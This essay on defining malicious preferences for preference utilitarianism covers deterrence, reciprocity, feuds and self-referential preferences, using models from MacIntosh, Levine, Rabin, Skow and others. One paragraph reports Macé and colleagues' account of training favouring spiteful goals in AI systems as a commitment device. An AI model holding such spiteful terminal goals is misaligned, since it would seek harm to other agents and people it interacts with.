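The main example in MacIntosh's *Preference-Revision and the Paradoxes of Instrumental Rationality* (1992) is a nuclear power that wants as little harm as possible to come to anyone. An enemy will attack unless the nuclear power is ready to retaliate. But after an attack, retaliation would only increase the harm, since everyone will die and nobody will be left to deter. MacIntosh argued that a rational person in this position would come to want retaliation.

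Suppose Ann rules a country, an attack would do 100 units of harm, and retaliation would do another 50. If she is not ready to retaliate, the chance of an attack is 90 percent and the expected harm is 90 units. If she is ready, the chance falls to 1 percent and the expected harm to 1.5 units. Her aversion to harm therefore gives her a strong reason to be ready to retaliate, even though the same aversion would lead her not to retaliate after an attack.

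Philosophers disagree about what Ann should do. David Gauthier held that retaliating is rational because it was rational to adopt the disposition to retaliate. Mark Vorobej replied that retaliation would be irrational after an attack, so a rational person who dislikes harm cannot intend it. MacIntosh argues that Ann should change her preferences so that she prefers the least possible harm except after an attack, when she prefers retaliation for its own sake. If the attack comes, retaliating will then be what she most wants. He adds that she should want to retaliate only against an enemy whom her readiness to do so would have deterred. If she learns that the enemy had been certain to attack regardless of what she wanted, her new preference gives her no reason to strike back.

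MacIntosh distinguishes an instrumental preference, such as Jones's preference for going to Chicago, from an instrumental reason for having a preference. Ann acquired her preference because having it would deter, but it is a preference for retaliation itself, and she keeps it when deterrence fails.

Macé and colleagues describe a similar process in AI systems, where training might favour a spiteful goal because other agents give in to a system that is willing to be harmed in a fight. They call this spite as a commitment device. Such spite can be terminal even though a device is a means to something, because the agent need not be the one who uses it as a means. In MacIntosh's example, Ann did use it as one, but only before she changed her preferences. The commitment also works only if the preference is terminal. If Ann wanted retaliation only as a deterrent, she would stop wanting it once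 deterrence failed, and an enemy who knew this would not fear it.

With the words "at least under some conditions" added, the basic definition makes Ann's new preference malicious if she wants the enemy's preferences frustrated, whatever they are. (If she simply wants missiles launched, the switch test will show this.) It seems harsh to call her malicious when she acquired the preference out of concern for everyone, including the enemy. Perhaps a good enough origin should excuse a final preference.

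Gregory Kavka thought that someone who arranges to acquire such a preference is arranging her own corruption. MacIntosh replied that her original preferences recommended the change, so she has not gone wrong by their standard. This is a good defence of her decision, but it does not show that the preference she acquires is innocent. As an example of ordinary people changing their values for gain, MacIntosh describes a teenager whom others will accept only if he really stops caring about their approval. Suppose instead that a gang accepts only boys who really want outsiders to fail, and a lonely boy brings himself to want this. His original preferences also gave him an instrumental reason to acquire the new one, but it is plainly malicious.

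If we excused only the preferences that people acquire for benevolent reasons, the definition would no longer depend only on what people prefer. Two people who now want exactly the same thing would be classified differently because of their histories. A utilitarian also has little to gain from this exception. She already counts the benefits of deterrence, because the people it saves want to live. Once deterrence has failed, counting Ann's preference can only add to the case for killing more people.

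A preference that exists because it deters may also be much harsher than deterrence requires. Macé and colleagues give the example of a policy of punishing a single offence forever. If it works, nobody offends, so no one has to carry out the punishment, and training doesn't correct its harshness. They also cite a 2019 review by Jackson and colleagues, which suggests that people do not consciously consider deterrence when they decide how to take revenge, and sometimes take it in ways that make no sense as deterrence. Even if human vengefulness arose because it deters, we can infer little from that about what a particular avenger wants.

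### Narrowing the conditions

The words "at least under some conditions" make every sincere retaliator spiteful, including the owner of the stolen bicycle. Macé and colleagues intend this. Their examples of spite include vengefulness, a general wish to frustrate others and a wish to harm a particular group, and they exclude only punishment for instrumental reasons. This broad definition suits their aim of preventing destructive conflict, because an agent that values its opponent's losses has less to lose from a fight and more to gain from winning, however good its grievance. But a moral theorist may not want to class the bicycle's owner with a sadist, and could narrow the definition in several ways.

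One option is to require that a malicious preference be unconditional. The cyclist's preference would then not count as malicious, but neither would almost anyone else's. As Macé and colleagues note, few people want to do serious harm to others unconditionally, whereas vengefulness is ubiquitous and hostility to outsiders is widespread. Suppose Ann wants every one of Ben's plans to fail for as long as he lives in her street, but would forget about him if he moved. Her preference is conditional on where he lives, so it would not count as malicious under this requirement.

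Another approach is to list the conditions that excuse wanting someone else's preferences to be frustrated. The obvious condition is that Ben has wronged Ann, but a preference utilitarian cannot define a wrong without a standard from outside the theory. The nearest equivalent in terms of preferences is that Ben has knowingly frustrated one of Ann's. This excuses too much, since if he accepted a museum post that he knew she wanted, her wish for his ruin would be excused. It would even let one malicious preference excuse another. Suppose Ann has always wanted Ben to fail, for no reason, and he knows it. When he succeeds, he knowingly frustrates her preference, which excuses her for wanting him to fail next time. Requiring that the frustrated preference not be malicious would make the definition of malice circular.

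A third proposal is to excuse preferences that respond to something Ben did, but not those that respond to who he is. This would count hostility to a group as malicious, unless the bigot restated his complaint as one about how its members worship. But it would also excuse Ann for wanting Ben never to get anything he wants because he once corrected her pronunciation. Belief systems that condemn sinners to eternal torment, which Macé and colleagues mention as an extreme form of retribution, also respond to conduct. The proposal sets no limit on how much frustration a given act can excuse.

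The proposal can also be too strict. Suppose Ben badly wants Ann's life to be ruined but has never had a chance to do anything about it. Ann reads this in his diary and begins to hope that his plans fail. The proposal would classify her as malicious because Ben has done nothing to her, but it would excuse her if he had acted on his wish even once. If retaliation for an injury deserves an excuse, a response to sincere ill will seems to deserve one too.

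### A weight that depends on the other person

An economic model can make this response to another person's attitude precise. In Levine (1998), in *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, Ann values an outcome at x + wy, where x is her own payoff, y is Ben's, and

w = (a<sub>A</sub> + λa<sub>B</sub>) / (1 + λ).

Each person has a number a between −1 and 1, which is positive for an altruistic person and negative for a spiteful one. The number λ, between 0 and 1, measures how much Ann's attitude to Ben depends on what he is like. If λ is 0, she puts the same weight on everyone else's payoff. Hirota's description of Levine's weights as fixed is true only in this case.

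Suppose Ann is mildly kind, with a = 0.29, Ben is very spiteful, with a = −0.9, and λ is 0.45. The weight that she puts on his payoff is

w = (0.29 − 0.45 × 0.9) / 1.45 ≈ −0.08.

She would pay up to 8 pence to make Ben lose a pound. If he were like her, the weight would be 0.29, and she would pay up to 29 pence to give him a pound.

These numbers are Levine's estimates, based mainly on an experiment that Alvin Roth and colleagues ran in four countries. In this "ultimatum game", one player demands a share of $10. The other can accept what is left or reject it, in which case neither gets anything. In the last of ten rounds, 28 percent of the players demanded about $5, 52 percent about $6 and 20 percent about $7 or more. Levine treated these groups as three types of people. We can use the formula to calculate the weight that each type puts on each of the others.

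| Ann's type | Ben is spiteful (−0.9) | Ben is ordinary (−0.22) | Ben is kind (0.29) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind (28 percent) | −0.08 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Ordinary (52 percent) | −0.43 | −0.22 | −0.06 |
| Spiteful (20 percent) | −0.90 | −0.69 | −0.53 |

Levine's most useful result for understanding retaliation is that fixed weights cannot explain the experiment. Players accepted only 65 percent of the highest demands, from which he inferred that the ordinary type was indifferent between rejecting such a demand and accepting $3 while the other player got $7. Indifference means that 3 + 7w = 0, so w, the weight on the other player's money, is −3/7, or about −0.43. If ordinary players put this weight on everybody, they would have preferred to demand $7 themselves, but they demanded $6. Their behavior makes sense if their hostility is partly a response to the other player. In Levine's account, only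 spiteful people demand $7, and an ordinary person's weight on a spiteful one is −0.43.

The exact figures are less certain. Levine wrote that he chose them "somewhat arbitrarily" from a range that fitted the data, and he took the value for kind people from a different experiment, in which some players gave up money so that others could gain much more. He found that values of λ from about 0.35 to 0.49 were workable. Over that range, kind Ann's weight on spiteful Ben stays small and negative, going from about −0.02 to −0.10.

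The formula also separates Ann's own attitude from her reaction to Ben. Kind Ann's weight of −0.08 is the sum of 0.20, the weight she would put on the payoff of someone with a = 0, and −0.28, which is due to Ben's spite. Without his spite, she would wish him well. If Ann is the spiteful type, her weight on Ben's payoff is negative whatever he is like. Even if he were as altruistic as the model allows, with a = 1, it would be about −0.31.

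The ordinary type is a harder case. If Ann is of this type, her weight on Ben becomes positive when his a is above about 0.49, so her hostility would end if he became kind enough. But nobody in Levine's estimated population is that kind, so she puts a negative weight on everyone she could meet. We should therefore ask whether a change that we could reasonably expect of Ben would end Ann's hostility, not just whether any imaginable change would.

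### What Ben meant to do

In Levine's model, Ann cares whether Ben is a "nice" person. His actions, including how fairly he has treated her, matter to her only as evidence of this. Levine admitted that this might be too simple. John Van Huyck and colleagues had run an experiment in which players could hurt one another but could not respond to earlier play, and found much less spite than the model predicts. Levine took this as evidence that people also retaliate for how others have treated them.

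An earlier model, in Rabin (1993), in *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics*, makes Ann's attitude depend on what she thinks Ben is trying to do. Her utility is

U<sub>A</sub> = x + k<sub>B</sub>(1 + k<sub>A</sub>),

where x is her material payoff, k<sub>A</sub> is how kind she is being to Ben, and k<sub>B</sub> is how kind she believes he is being to her. To measure Ben's kindness, we take what he thinks Ann will do and list the payoffs he could then give her. Leaving aside options that are wasteful, in the sense that another would be better for one of them and no worse for the other, we find the midpoint between the most and the least he could give her. His kindness is the amount by which he exceeds or falls short of this midpoint, divided by the full range of what he could give her. If k<sub>B</sub> is negative, Ann gains by making k<sub>A</sub> negative too.

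In the model, Ann's preferences therefore depend on what Ben could have done instead. Suppose each can help the other by giving up something of their own. If Ben chooses to help, Ann may be willing to help him in return, provided she has to give up only a little. If the rules force him to help, she benefits just as much but feels no goodwill, so she does whatever suits her best. Likewise, she has no reason to retaliate if Ben could not have avoided the damage he did.

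Rabin's model takes account of intention, which the earlier proposals did not. Ben's harmful conduct excuses Ann's hostility only if she thinks he meant it, and a definition can include this condition without abandoning preferences, because what he meant to do is largely a matter of what he preferred. But Rabin also measures kindness against a fair payoff, and the midpoint he uses is a convention that neither Ann nor Ben has to accept. Levine's objection to such models was that no obvious notion of fairness applies to all games. A preference utilitarian can adopt Rabin's use of intention, but if she also adopts the midpoint, she is using a standard that does not come from anyone's preferences.

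### The feud

Both models suggest a way to distinguish reciprocity from malice by the structure of the preference. Ann's wish to frustrate Ben is reciprocal if it would disappear when his conduct or attitude changed. If it would not, it is malicious in a narrower sense than that of the basic definition. The change has to be one he can still make. Ben cannot undo stealing the bicycle, but he can return it and be sorry. If this would satisfy Ann, she is reciprocating. If nothing he could do now would satisfy her, his conduct explains how her hostility began, but it no longer depends on what he does.

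A feud is a hard test for this distinction because each side's hostility is the other's reason for being hostile. In a small example from Rabin's model, Ann prefers the opera and Ben prefers boxing, but each would rather go with the other than alone. Going together is worth 2X to the person whose favourite they choose and X to the other, and going alone is worth nothing. Suppose each expects the other to stay away out of hostility. If Ann goes to the boxing, she gets X but loses 1 by failing to return Ben's unkindness, which leaves her with X − 1. If she goes to the opera alone, she gets 0. When X is less than 1, she goes alone, and Ben reasons in the same way. If they expected goodwill from each other, they could go to either event together.

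Neither Ann nor Ben needs to have started the feud. Each one's hostility would end if the other's did, so both are reciprocating, and the feud contains no malice in the narrower sense. A mediator could end it by convincing each side that the other was ready to stop. But the mediator could do nothing if Ben were Levine's spiteful type, who would still want Ann to lose after she had made peace. Rabin also proved that every game in his model has at least one "unkind equilibrium", so changing the rules cannot guarantee that people will part on good terms.

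The distinction also lets us identify people who use a feud as an excuse for malice. Suppose Ben has a baby son, and Ann wants the boy's hopes disappointed when he grows up, because he belongs to Ben's family. The boy has done nothing to her and has no hostile attitude to give up, so her wish is not a response to him, even though his father hates her.

But a utilitarian should not count hostile preferences merely because they are reciprocal. Suppose two large families are feuding, and each member of Ann's family wants Ben's barn to burn down because its loss would frustrate him. If these wishes count, a large enough family can outweigh Ben's wish to keep his barn, just as enough bigots could outweigh a minority. Harsanyi's argument from goodwill applies here too. The exclusion should therefore cover any final preference for another person's frustration while someone holds it, whatever condition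 brought it about. Whether peace would end Ann's preference matters for what we think of her and how we might stop the feud, but it does not give her wish any weight while the feud lasts.

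## Handling preferences that refer to each other

The basic definition covers Ben's preference "whatever it is", including a preference about Ann's preferences. Whether Ann gets what she wants then depends on whether Ben does, and vice versa. Sometimes this circularity leaves no consistent answer, so a utilitarian cannot work out who is satisfied. It also creates a problem for the definition of malice when Ann wants to frustrate somebody else's malicious preference.

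### Two people with one preference each

Suppose Ann's only preference is that Ben's preference be frustrated, and Ben's only preference is that Ann's be satisfied. If Ann's preference is satisfied, then so is Ben's, which means that hers is frustrated. If Ann's preference is frustrated, then so is Ben's, which means that hers is satisfied. Either assumption therefore leads to a contradiction.

Now suppose Ben is as hostile as Ann and wants only that her preference be frustrated. There is no contradiction if Ann's preference is satisfied and Ben's is frustrated, as she wanted, or if Ann's is frustrated and Ben's is satisfied.

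| Ann's preference | Ben's preference | If Ben is devoted to Ann | If Ben is hostile to Ann |
|---|---|---|---|
| satisfied | satisfied | inconsistent | inconsistent |
| satisfied | frustrated | inconsistent | consistent |
| frustrated | satisfied | inconsistent | consistent |
| frustrated | frustrated | inconsistent | inconsistent |

When both are hostile, nothing determines which of them wins, because they have the same attitude to each other and no other fact is relevant.

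Preferences that refer to each other can cause this problem even without malice. If Ann and Ben each want only that the other be satisfied, it is consistent for both to be satisfied or for neither to be. In any circle where each person's only preference is about whether the next person's preference is satisfied, there are two consistent answers if the number of hostile preferences is even and none if it is odd. For example, if Ann wants Ben thwarted, Ben wants Carl thwarted and Carl wants Ann thwarted, then Ann's success means Ben's failure, which means Carl's success, which means Ann's failure.

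Philosophers have studied such cases as a problem for theories on which a person's life goes well to the extent that her desires are satisfied. In *A paradox for some theories of welfare*, Bradley (2007) imagines a man, Epimenides, who has a desire of strength 5 for an apple, which he does not get, and a desire of strength 10 for his life to go badly. If the second desire is satisfied, his life is worth 10 − 5 = 5, so it goes well and the desire is frustrated. If the second desire is frustrated, his life is worth −10 − 5 = −15, so it goes badly and the desire is satisfied.

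Bradley also describes someone who lives for two days. On Tuesday he wants only that his life not go well on Wednesday, and on Wednesday he wants only that it go well on Tuesday. His Tuesday preference is like Ann's, and his Wednesday preference is like the devoted Ben's. Skow's *Preferentism and the Paradox of Desire* (2009) gives the two-person version, in which the first person wants the second to be well off and the second wants the first to be badly off.

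Real people have more than one preference, so whether their preferences are paradoxical can depend on an ordinary fact. Suppose Ann wants all of Ben's preferences frustrated, while Ben wants Ann to be satisfied and also wants a cup of tea. If he gets his tea, her preference is frustrated, and so is his wish for her to be satisfied, which is consistent. If the kettle is broken and he gets no tea, the contradiction returns.

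### Classifying and counting

These contradictions concern whether preferences are satisfied, which makes the preferences hard for a utilitarian to count. They don't affect which preferences are malicious, because the basic definition depends only on a preference's content. Ann's preference is still malicious under that definition, and the devoted Ben's is still innocent.

If both preferences are hostile, excluding malicious preferences solves the problem. Suppose Ann's preference has a strength of 10 and Ben's a strength of 4, and the utilitarian subtracts frustrated preferences from satisfied ones. The total is 6 if Ann's preference is satisfied and Ben's is frustrated, and −6 if it is the other way around. The utilitarian cannot tell which total is right, but she doesn't need to if she excludes both preferences.

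If Ben is devoted, leaving Ann's preference out of the total is not enough. His preference still counts, and whether it is satisfied still depends on whether hers is.

Excluding malicious preferences from what makes a person well off does help if Ben wants Ann to be well off, as in Skow's version, rather than wanting her malicious preference to be satisfied. Ann has no other preferences, so she is neither well off nor badly off. Ben's wish is therefore frustrated, which makes him badly off. This satisfies Ann's preference but does not make her better off, so no contradiction follows.

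Bradley considers a general proposal of this kind, that only desires for worthy things make a life better. He objects that its defenders must explain which things are worthy, and that this is "no small feat". A definition of malice would partly explain this, but only where one person wishes another ill, so it would not help with Epimenides, who wishes himself ill.

Another response is that nobody can have the preferences in these examples. Chris Heathwood, whom Bradley and Skow both discuss, pointed out that a desire for one's own desires to be mostly frustrated can be contradictory whatever theory of welfare is true, so everyone needs a solution. It may be that such desires are impossible. One reason, which Skow offers, is that if having a desire means being disposed to bring about certain states of affairs, there must be a consistent way to divide the states into those the person wants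 and those she does not.

It is hard to believe that Ann's malice and Ben's devotion could not exist together, since each is possible on its own. If they could not, Ann would have to lose her ill will whenever a man she had targeted became devoted to her, even if she never heard about it. Skow has a similar example about one person, a man who wants peanuts with a strength of 20 and wants to be badly off with a strength of 10. While he eats the peanuts his welfare is 10, and there is no contradiction. But his desire for peanuts weakens as he eats, and once its strength falls below 10 the contradiction appears. He would then have to stop wanting to be badly off, although he would insist that only his appetite had changed.

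### Satisfaction by degrees

Skow's solution is to let satisfaction come in degrees, from 1 for a fully satisfied desire to −1 for a fully frustrated one. A person who wants to be badly off can then have this desire partly satisfied. As his welfare rises, the desire becomes steadily less satisfied, which lowers his welfare, and at some level the two effects balance.

We can apply this to Ann and the devoted Ben by writing s<sub>A</sub> and s<sub>B</sub> for the degrees to which their preferences are satisfied. On the simplest version, her hostility means that s<sub>A</sub> = −s<sub>B</sub>, and his devotion means that s<sub>B</sub> = s<sub>A</sub>. Both equations hold only if both degrees are 0, so each preference is halfway between satisfied and frustrated. The drawback is that nobody can have a desire of this kind with a sharp cut-off, so that it is either wholly satisfied or not satisfied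 at all. Skow accepts this consequence in the case of wanting to be badly off.

Degrees do not help when both are hostile. Each then has the same equation, s<sub>A</sub> = −s<sub>B</sub>, which any pair of opposite numbers satisfies, so there are infinitely many consistent answers instead of two. One might choose 0 for both because of the symmetry. Skow makes the same suggestion about a related case, someone whose only desire is to be well off, but he notes that symmetry does not rule out other answers. He adds that there may be no fact about how well off this person is. A utilitarian needs a number for her total, so she cannot leave the question open unless she excludes the preference.

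### Weighing each other's utility

Economists have studied a similar circle in which each person's utility depends on the other's. Let v<sub>A</sub> measure how far Ann's base-level preferences are satisfied, such as those for food or a quiet night. Let U<sub>A</sub> be her utility once we include her hostility to Ben, and let a be the strength of that hostility. Define v<sub>B</sub>, U<sub>B</sub> and b for Ben in the same way. Then

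U<sub>A</sub> = v<sub>A</sub> − aU<sub>B</sub> and U<sub>B</sub> = v<sub>B</sub> − bU<sub>A</sub>.

Substituting Ben's equation into Ann's gives U<sub>A</sub> = v<sub>A</sub> − av<sub>B</sub> + abU<sub>A</sub>, and so, unless ab = 1,

U<sub>A</sub> = (v<sub>A</sub> − av<sub>B</sub>) / (1 − ab).

In the table, v<sub>A</sub> = 10 and v<sub>B</sub> = 6. The last column shows what happens if Ann gets one more unit of what she wants for herself.

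| Hostility | U<sub>A</sub> | U<sub>B</sub> | If v<sub>A</sub> rises from 10 to 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = b = 0.5 | 9.33 | 1.33 | Ann gains 1.33 and Ben loses 0.67 |
| a = b = 1 | no solution | no solution | still no solution |
| a = b = 2 | 0.67 | 4.67 | Ann loses 0.33 and Ben gains 0.67 |

With hostility of 0.5, the two utilities converge. Suppose Ann and Ben start at 10 and 6, before either has taken the other into account. Ann then subtracts half of Ben's 6, which leaves her with 7, and Ben subtracts half of Ann's 10, which leaves him with 1. Each is now doing worse, which raises the other's utility, so they move to 9.5 and 2.5. The next step takes them to 8.75 and 1.25. The swings keep shrinking, and the utilities settle at about 9.33 and 1.33.

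With hostility of 1, Ann's equation requires the two utilities to add up to 10, while Ben's requires them to add up to 6, so no pair of utilities solves both. If v<sub>A</sub> and v<sub>B</sub> were both 6, any two utilities adding up to 6 would solve both equations. The same indeterminacy arises when two hostile people have no other preferences.

With hostility of 2, there is exactly one solution, but it is absurd. Getting more of what she wants makes Ann worse off and pleases Ben, who hates her. If Ann gains one extra unit, Ben loses 2, so Ann gains another 4, so Ben loses another 8, and so on without end. The solution satisfies both equations, but Ann and Ben would never reach it by reacting to each other.

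Ray and Vohra (2020), in *Games of Love and Hate*, illustrate this case with a story they credit to the economist Ted Bergstrom. Hatfield and McCoy hate each other, so each puts a weight of −2 on the other's utility. Each also enjoys his own whiskey, of which he can drink up to one unit. Solving the equations shows that each man's utility is two-thirds of the other's whiskey minus one-third of his own. Each therefore abstains, although both would be better off if both drank. Love can also have perverse effects. In an example that Ray and Vohra take from an earlier paper by Pearce, two people each put a weight of 2 on the other's utility, and the solution implies that anything either of them enjoys makes both worse off.

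Two hostile people's utilities remain sensible as long as ab is less than 1. Each effect that returns to Ann through Ben is then smaller than the last, and a gain in her own goods makes her better off and Ben worse off. The condition uses the product because a and b each depend on the units of utility. If we measure Ben's utility in units half the size, a halves and b doubles, but ab stays the same. The condition therefore allows Ann's hostility to Ben, a, to be 3, provided his hostility to her, b, is below one-third.

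For larger groups, Bergstrom (1999), in *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions*, asked when people who care about each other's utility have well-defined preferences over allocations of goods. He showed that the theory of dominant-diagonal matrices can be used to study the well-behaved systems. In the simplest kind of dominant-diagonal matrix, each diagonal entry is larger than the sum of the other entries in its row, ignoring minus signs. Here, this means that the weights each person puts on everybody else's utility must add up to less than 1, again ignoring minus signs. The condition therefore applies to hostility as well as to benevolence, which was Bergstrom's subject. If Ann hates ten neighbours equally, she meets the condition only if she hates each with a strength below one-tenth.

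### When hatred is only a description

Ray and Vohra call a system coherent if it has exactly one solution and very high or very low utilities do not produce still more extreme ones. With our two equations, this requires a and b each to be less than 1. They prove a theorem about people whose utility depends only on their own actions and other people's utilities, with any mixture of love and hate. If the system is coherent, remains so when we fix some people's utilities, and has no sudden jumps, then every equilibrium is efficient. An equilibrium is an outcome in which nobody can do better by changing only her own action. It is efficient if no other outcome would make somebody better off and nobody worse off.

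The theorem does not show that malice is harmless, because in these models Ann can affect Ben only by faring well or badly herself. She cannot harm him directly, for example by burning down his barn. But the theorem does help to show when people are wrongly described as malicious. Suppose Ann and Ben can each cooperate or not. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that person gets 1 and the other gets 4. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which two people who care only about themselves both refuse to cooperate and end up with 2 each instead of 3.

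Ray and Vohra show that we can also describe these two people as hating each other. In all four outcomes, Ann's payoff is 9 − 2U<sub>B</sub> if she cooperates and 6 − 2U<sub>B</sub> if she does not. When both cooperate, for example, she gets 9 − 2 × 3 = 3. The formula gives her a hostility of 2, although she may not care how Ben fares. Since the equilibrium is inefficient, the theorem implies that any description of this game in terms of attitudes to each other's utility must be incoherent or contain sudden jumps. A negative weight in a formula is therefore poor evidence of malice, especially if it is large enough to cause such incoherence or jumps.

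### Starting with base-level preferences

The usual way to avoid the circularity is to define malice over base-level preferences first. Ann is then malicious if she has a final preference that Ben's base-level preference, whatever it is, be frustrated. Ben's devotion to Ann is a preference that her preference be satisfied, so it is not base-level and cannot form a circle with her malice.

Paes Leme and colleagues avoid circularity because a bidder's ill will in their model concerns only what other people get and pay, not whether those people achieve their own secondary goals. In Levine's model, the weight one person gives another depends on the other's attitude but still applies to the other's money. Ray and Vohra report that the economist Paul Samuelson gave each person a first-order utility that depended only on her own goods, and a second-order utility that depended on everybody's first-order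 utilities. He saw that one could go on to third-order utilities and beyond, but he did not pursue this because, if the process converged, each person's utility would depend only on the first-order utilities anyway.

The formula for U<sub>A</sub> supports his claim. It is U<sub>A</sub> = (v<sub>A</sub> − av<sub>B</sub>) / (1 − ab), and the denominator is a positive constant when ab is less than 1. Dividing by a positive constant does not change the order of Ann's preferences, so with two people and moderate hostility, restricting her concern about Ben's preferences to his base-level ones leaves her ranking of outcomes unchanged.

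The restricted definition misses a cruel kind of preference that can arise when Ben loves a third person. Suppose he has a son, Carl, and wants Carl to get whatever Carl wants. Ann has nothing against Carl, but she wants this wish of Ben's frustrated. If she hates Ben with a strength of 0.5, and Ben cares about Carl with a strength of 0.8, each unit that Carl gains makes Ann 0.4 units worse off. Under the restricted definition, her wish is not malicious towards Ben, because his love for Carl is not a base-level preference. It is not malicious towards Carl either, since she wants him to fail only because this would frustrate Ben.

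Whether Ann's preference counts as malicious also depends on what Ben wants for his son, Carl. If Ben wants Carl to become a doctor, his preference is base-level, and Ann's wish to thwart it is malicious. If he wants Carl to have whatever career Carl prefers, his preference is not base-level, and Ann's wish to thwart it is not malicious. The definition therefore gives Ben less protection from Ann when he leaves the choice to his son. A stricter version, which considers only what Ben wants for himself, would not protect him in either case.

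Bradley makes the related objection that it is ad hoc for a theory of welfare to ignore desires about desires merely to avoid the paradox. A smoker may want to be rid of her desire to smoke, and it seems good for her if she succeeds. Another person gives up most of her desires after reading Epicurus, regrets it, and wants them back. The restriction to base-level preferences allows both wishes, because they are about having a desire, not about satisfying or frustrating one. But the objection applies fully to Ben's love for his son, which the restriction does exclude.

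A better approach is to sort preferences into levels. Base-level preferences are at level 0, and any other preference is one level above the highest-level preference it is about. Carl's wish to become a doctor is at level 0, Ben's wish that Carl get what he wants is at level 1, and Ann's wish to thwart Ben is at level 2. If malice is a final preference for frustrating another person's preference at any lower level, Ann's wish is malicious. Preferences lack a level only if they form a circle, depend on one, or form a chain with no bottom.

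### The enemy of malice

Levels also help when the basic definition seems to treat someone unfairly. Suppose Carl wants the village bench painted green. Ben does not care about the colour, but he wants Carl's preference frustrated. Ann does not care about the colour or about Carl, but she hates to see malice succeed, so she wants Ben's preference frustrated.

Most people who oppose malice are an easier case, because they want to protect the victim. If that were Ann's motive, she would want the bench green even if Ben had no interest in it. But Ann would lose interest if Ben did. If Carl changed his mind and wanted a red bench, Ben would want it any colour but red, and Ann would want it red. She wants Ben's preference frustrated for its own sake, on the condition that it is malicious. With the words "at least under some conditions" added, the basic definition therefore classifies her preference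 as malicious. The opponent of slavery could reply that she wanted nobody to own anybody. Ann cannot say anything similar, because malice is itself a wish for frustration, and she cannot describe what she opposes without mentioning frustration.

It would be perverse to put her in the same class as Ben. The obvious repair is to add "unless Ben's preference is malicious", but this uses the word that we are trying to define. With levels, we can classify the lower preferences first and then refer to the result:

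> A preference is malicious if it is a final preference that another person's lower-level preference be frustrated, unless it is directed only at preferences already marked as malicious.

No preference is marked at level 0, because base-level preferences do not mention frustration. The table continues upwards from level 0 and adds Dora, who wants Ann's preference frustrated.

| Person | What the person wants | Level | Malicious? | Satisfied if the bench is |
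|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carl | A green bench | 0 | no | green |
| Ben | Carl's preference frustrated | 1 | yes | not green |
| Ann | Ben's preference frustrated | 2 | no | green |
| Dora | Ann's preference frustrated | 3 | yes | not green |

Dora wants an innocent preference frustrated, and she can get what she wants only if Ben gets what he wants. These facts support the verdict on her, which may look odd because she wishes Carl no harm.

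The word "only" in the definition distinguishes someone who opposes another person's malicious preferences from someone who opposes all of that person's preferences. Suppose Ann wants all of Ben's preferences to be frustrated. She is pleased when his plan to thwart Carl fails, but her preference is malicious because it also covers his harmless wishes. We can test for this by replacing Ben's plan with a harmless hobby and asking whether Ann still wants him to fail.

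The exception covers opposition to malicious preferences, but not to the people who have them. If Ann discovers Ben's ill will towards Carl and begins to hope that Ben's vegetables die, she wants more than for his malice to fail, so the exception doesn't cover her hope. If she says that he deserves to lose them, she is a retributivist, and the definition treats her as one.

Suppose Ann enjoys defeating malice so much that she would rather Ben plotted against Carl and failed than never plotted at all. Her preference is directed only at malicious preferences, so it is also not malicious under the definition, although she fails the no-desire test. Ann is a less attractive character, but this result seems tolerable as long as she does not want Carl to be harmed. If she starts encouraging Ben to plot, Carl's preference for being left alone will count against her.

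### Two people who each call the other malicious

Suppose Ann says that Ben's preference about her is malicious and wants it frustrated for that reason, while Ben says the same about hers. If they also disagree about something else, we can usually use the levels to tell who is right, regardless of who accused the other first. For example, if Ben wants Ann's roses to die because she wants them to live, he has a malicious preference at level 1. Ann's wish for it to fail is therefore innocent, and if Ben wants that wish frustrated, he has another malicious preference at level 3.

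Both accusations may be correct. If Ann also wants Ben's barn to burn down because he wants to keep it, each of them has a malicious preference at level 1 and an innocent preference at level 2 that the other's malice fail. A utilitarian can discard the wishes about the roses and the barn without condemning either of them for minding the other's spite.

If we remove the roses and the barn, Ann and Ben each object only to the other's objection. Ann's preference is about Ben's and his is about hers, so each would have to be at a higher level than the other. That is impossible, so neither preference has a level, and the procedure never reaches them.

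Applying the rule anyway does not settle whose preference is malicious. If we mark Ben's preference as malicious, Ann's is directed only at malice, so it is innocent. Ben then wants an innocent preference frustrated, which confirms that his is malicious. But we could also have started by marking Ann's. The same pattern arises when two hostile people each want only the other's frustration, with "malicious" and "innocent" here replacing "satisfied" and "frustrated". If three people accuse each other in a circle, there is no consistent way to mark them. Calling both Ann and Ben half malicious would be fair to them, but it would not settle which preferences a utilitarian should exclude.

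We can make more progress by asking what each would want if the other's preference were harmless, such as a wish for a cup of tea. If Ann would still want Ben's preference frustrated, she wants it frustrated whatever it is, and the basic definition counts her as malicious without using levels. If she would drop her objection, she wants it frustrated only if it is malicious. The same question applies to Ben. If only one of them would drop the objection, that person's accusation is correct. If neither would, both accusations are correct.

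If both would drop their preference, neither is malicious, and each is wrong to think the other is. Each preference applies only if the other person is malicious, so neither applies. A utilitarian who treats a conditional preference as void when its condition is not met would count neither preference.

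## Deciding which of the target's preferences count

Ben's preferences can be a poor guide to what would hurt him. He may want something only because he is misinformed, or want it and wish that he didn't, or want very little because somebody has taught him to. The basic definition therefore seems to wrongly count people who thwart Ben for his own good as malicious, and to miss enemies who harm him by giving him what he wants.

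### The parent and the smoker's friend

The first worry is mostly unfounded. Ann doesn't want her small son Ben to run into the road after his ball, though he badly wants to. But she would let him go if the road were closed to traffic, and if he were standing in the road and didn't want to be there, she would still want him out of it. She wants him to be safe and doesn't value his frustration. Similarly, a friend who hopes a smoker will go without the cigarette he craves would gladly hand him a harmless one.

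One could instead try to clear these people by arguing that they do not frustrate what Ben really wants. Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, drew the distinctions this argument needs. A person's actual preferences are the ones his choices and statements indicate. His informed preferences are those he would have if he had all the relevant information and made full use of it, and an actual preference that conflicts with them is mistaken. In Harsanyi's example, Ron has pneumonia and wants medicine B, which would do him little good. Medicine A is the best treatment, so his informed preference is for A. Harsanyi also set aside spurious preferences, which he did not regard as real preferences, such as a neurotic's compulsion to keep washing his hands or a fashionable taste that someone pretends to have until he believes in it himself.

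Smokers are seldom misinformed in the way that Ron is. Harsanyi describes a heavy smoker called Jack, who has decided after much thought to quit but can rarely resist the urge to smoke. Jack's desire to smoke could be stronger than his desire to quit in the sense that he feels it more intensely, that he would choose to have it satisfied instead of the other, or that he acts on it. It may be stronger in the first and third senses. But he would choose to have his desire to quit satisfied, as he has shown by seeking medical help. A friend who hopes he goes without a cigarette therefore wants what Jack himself prefers.

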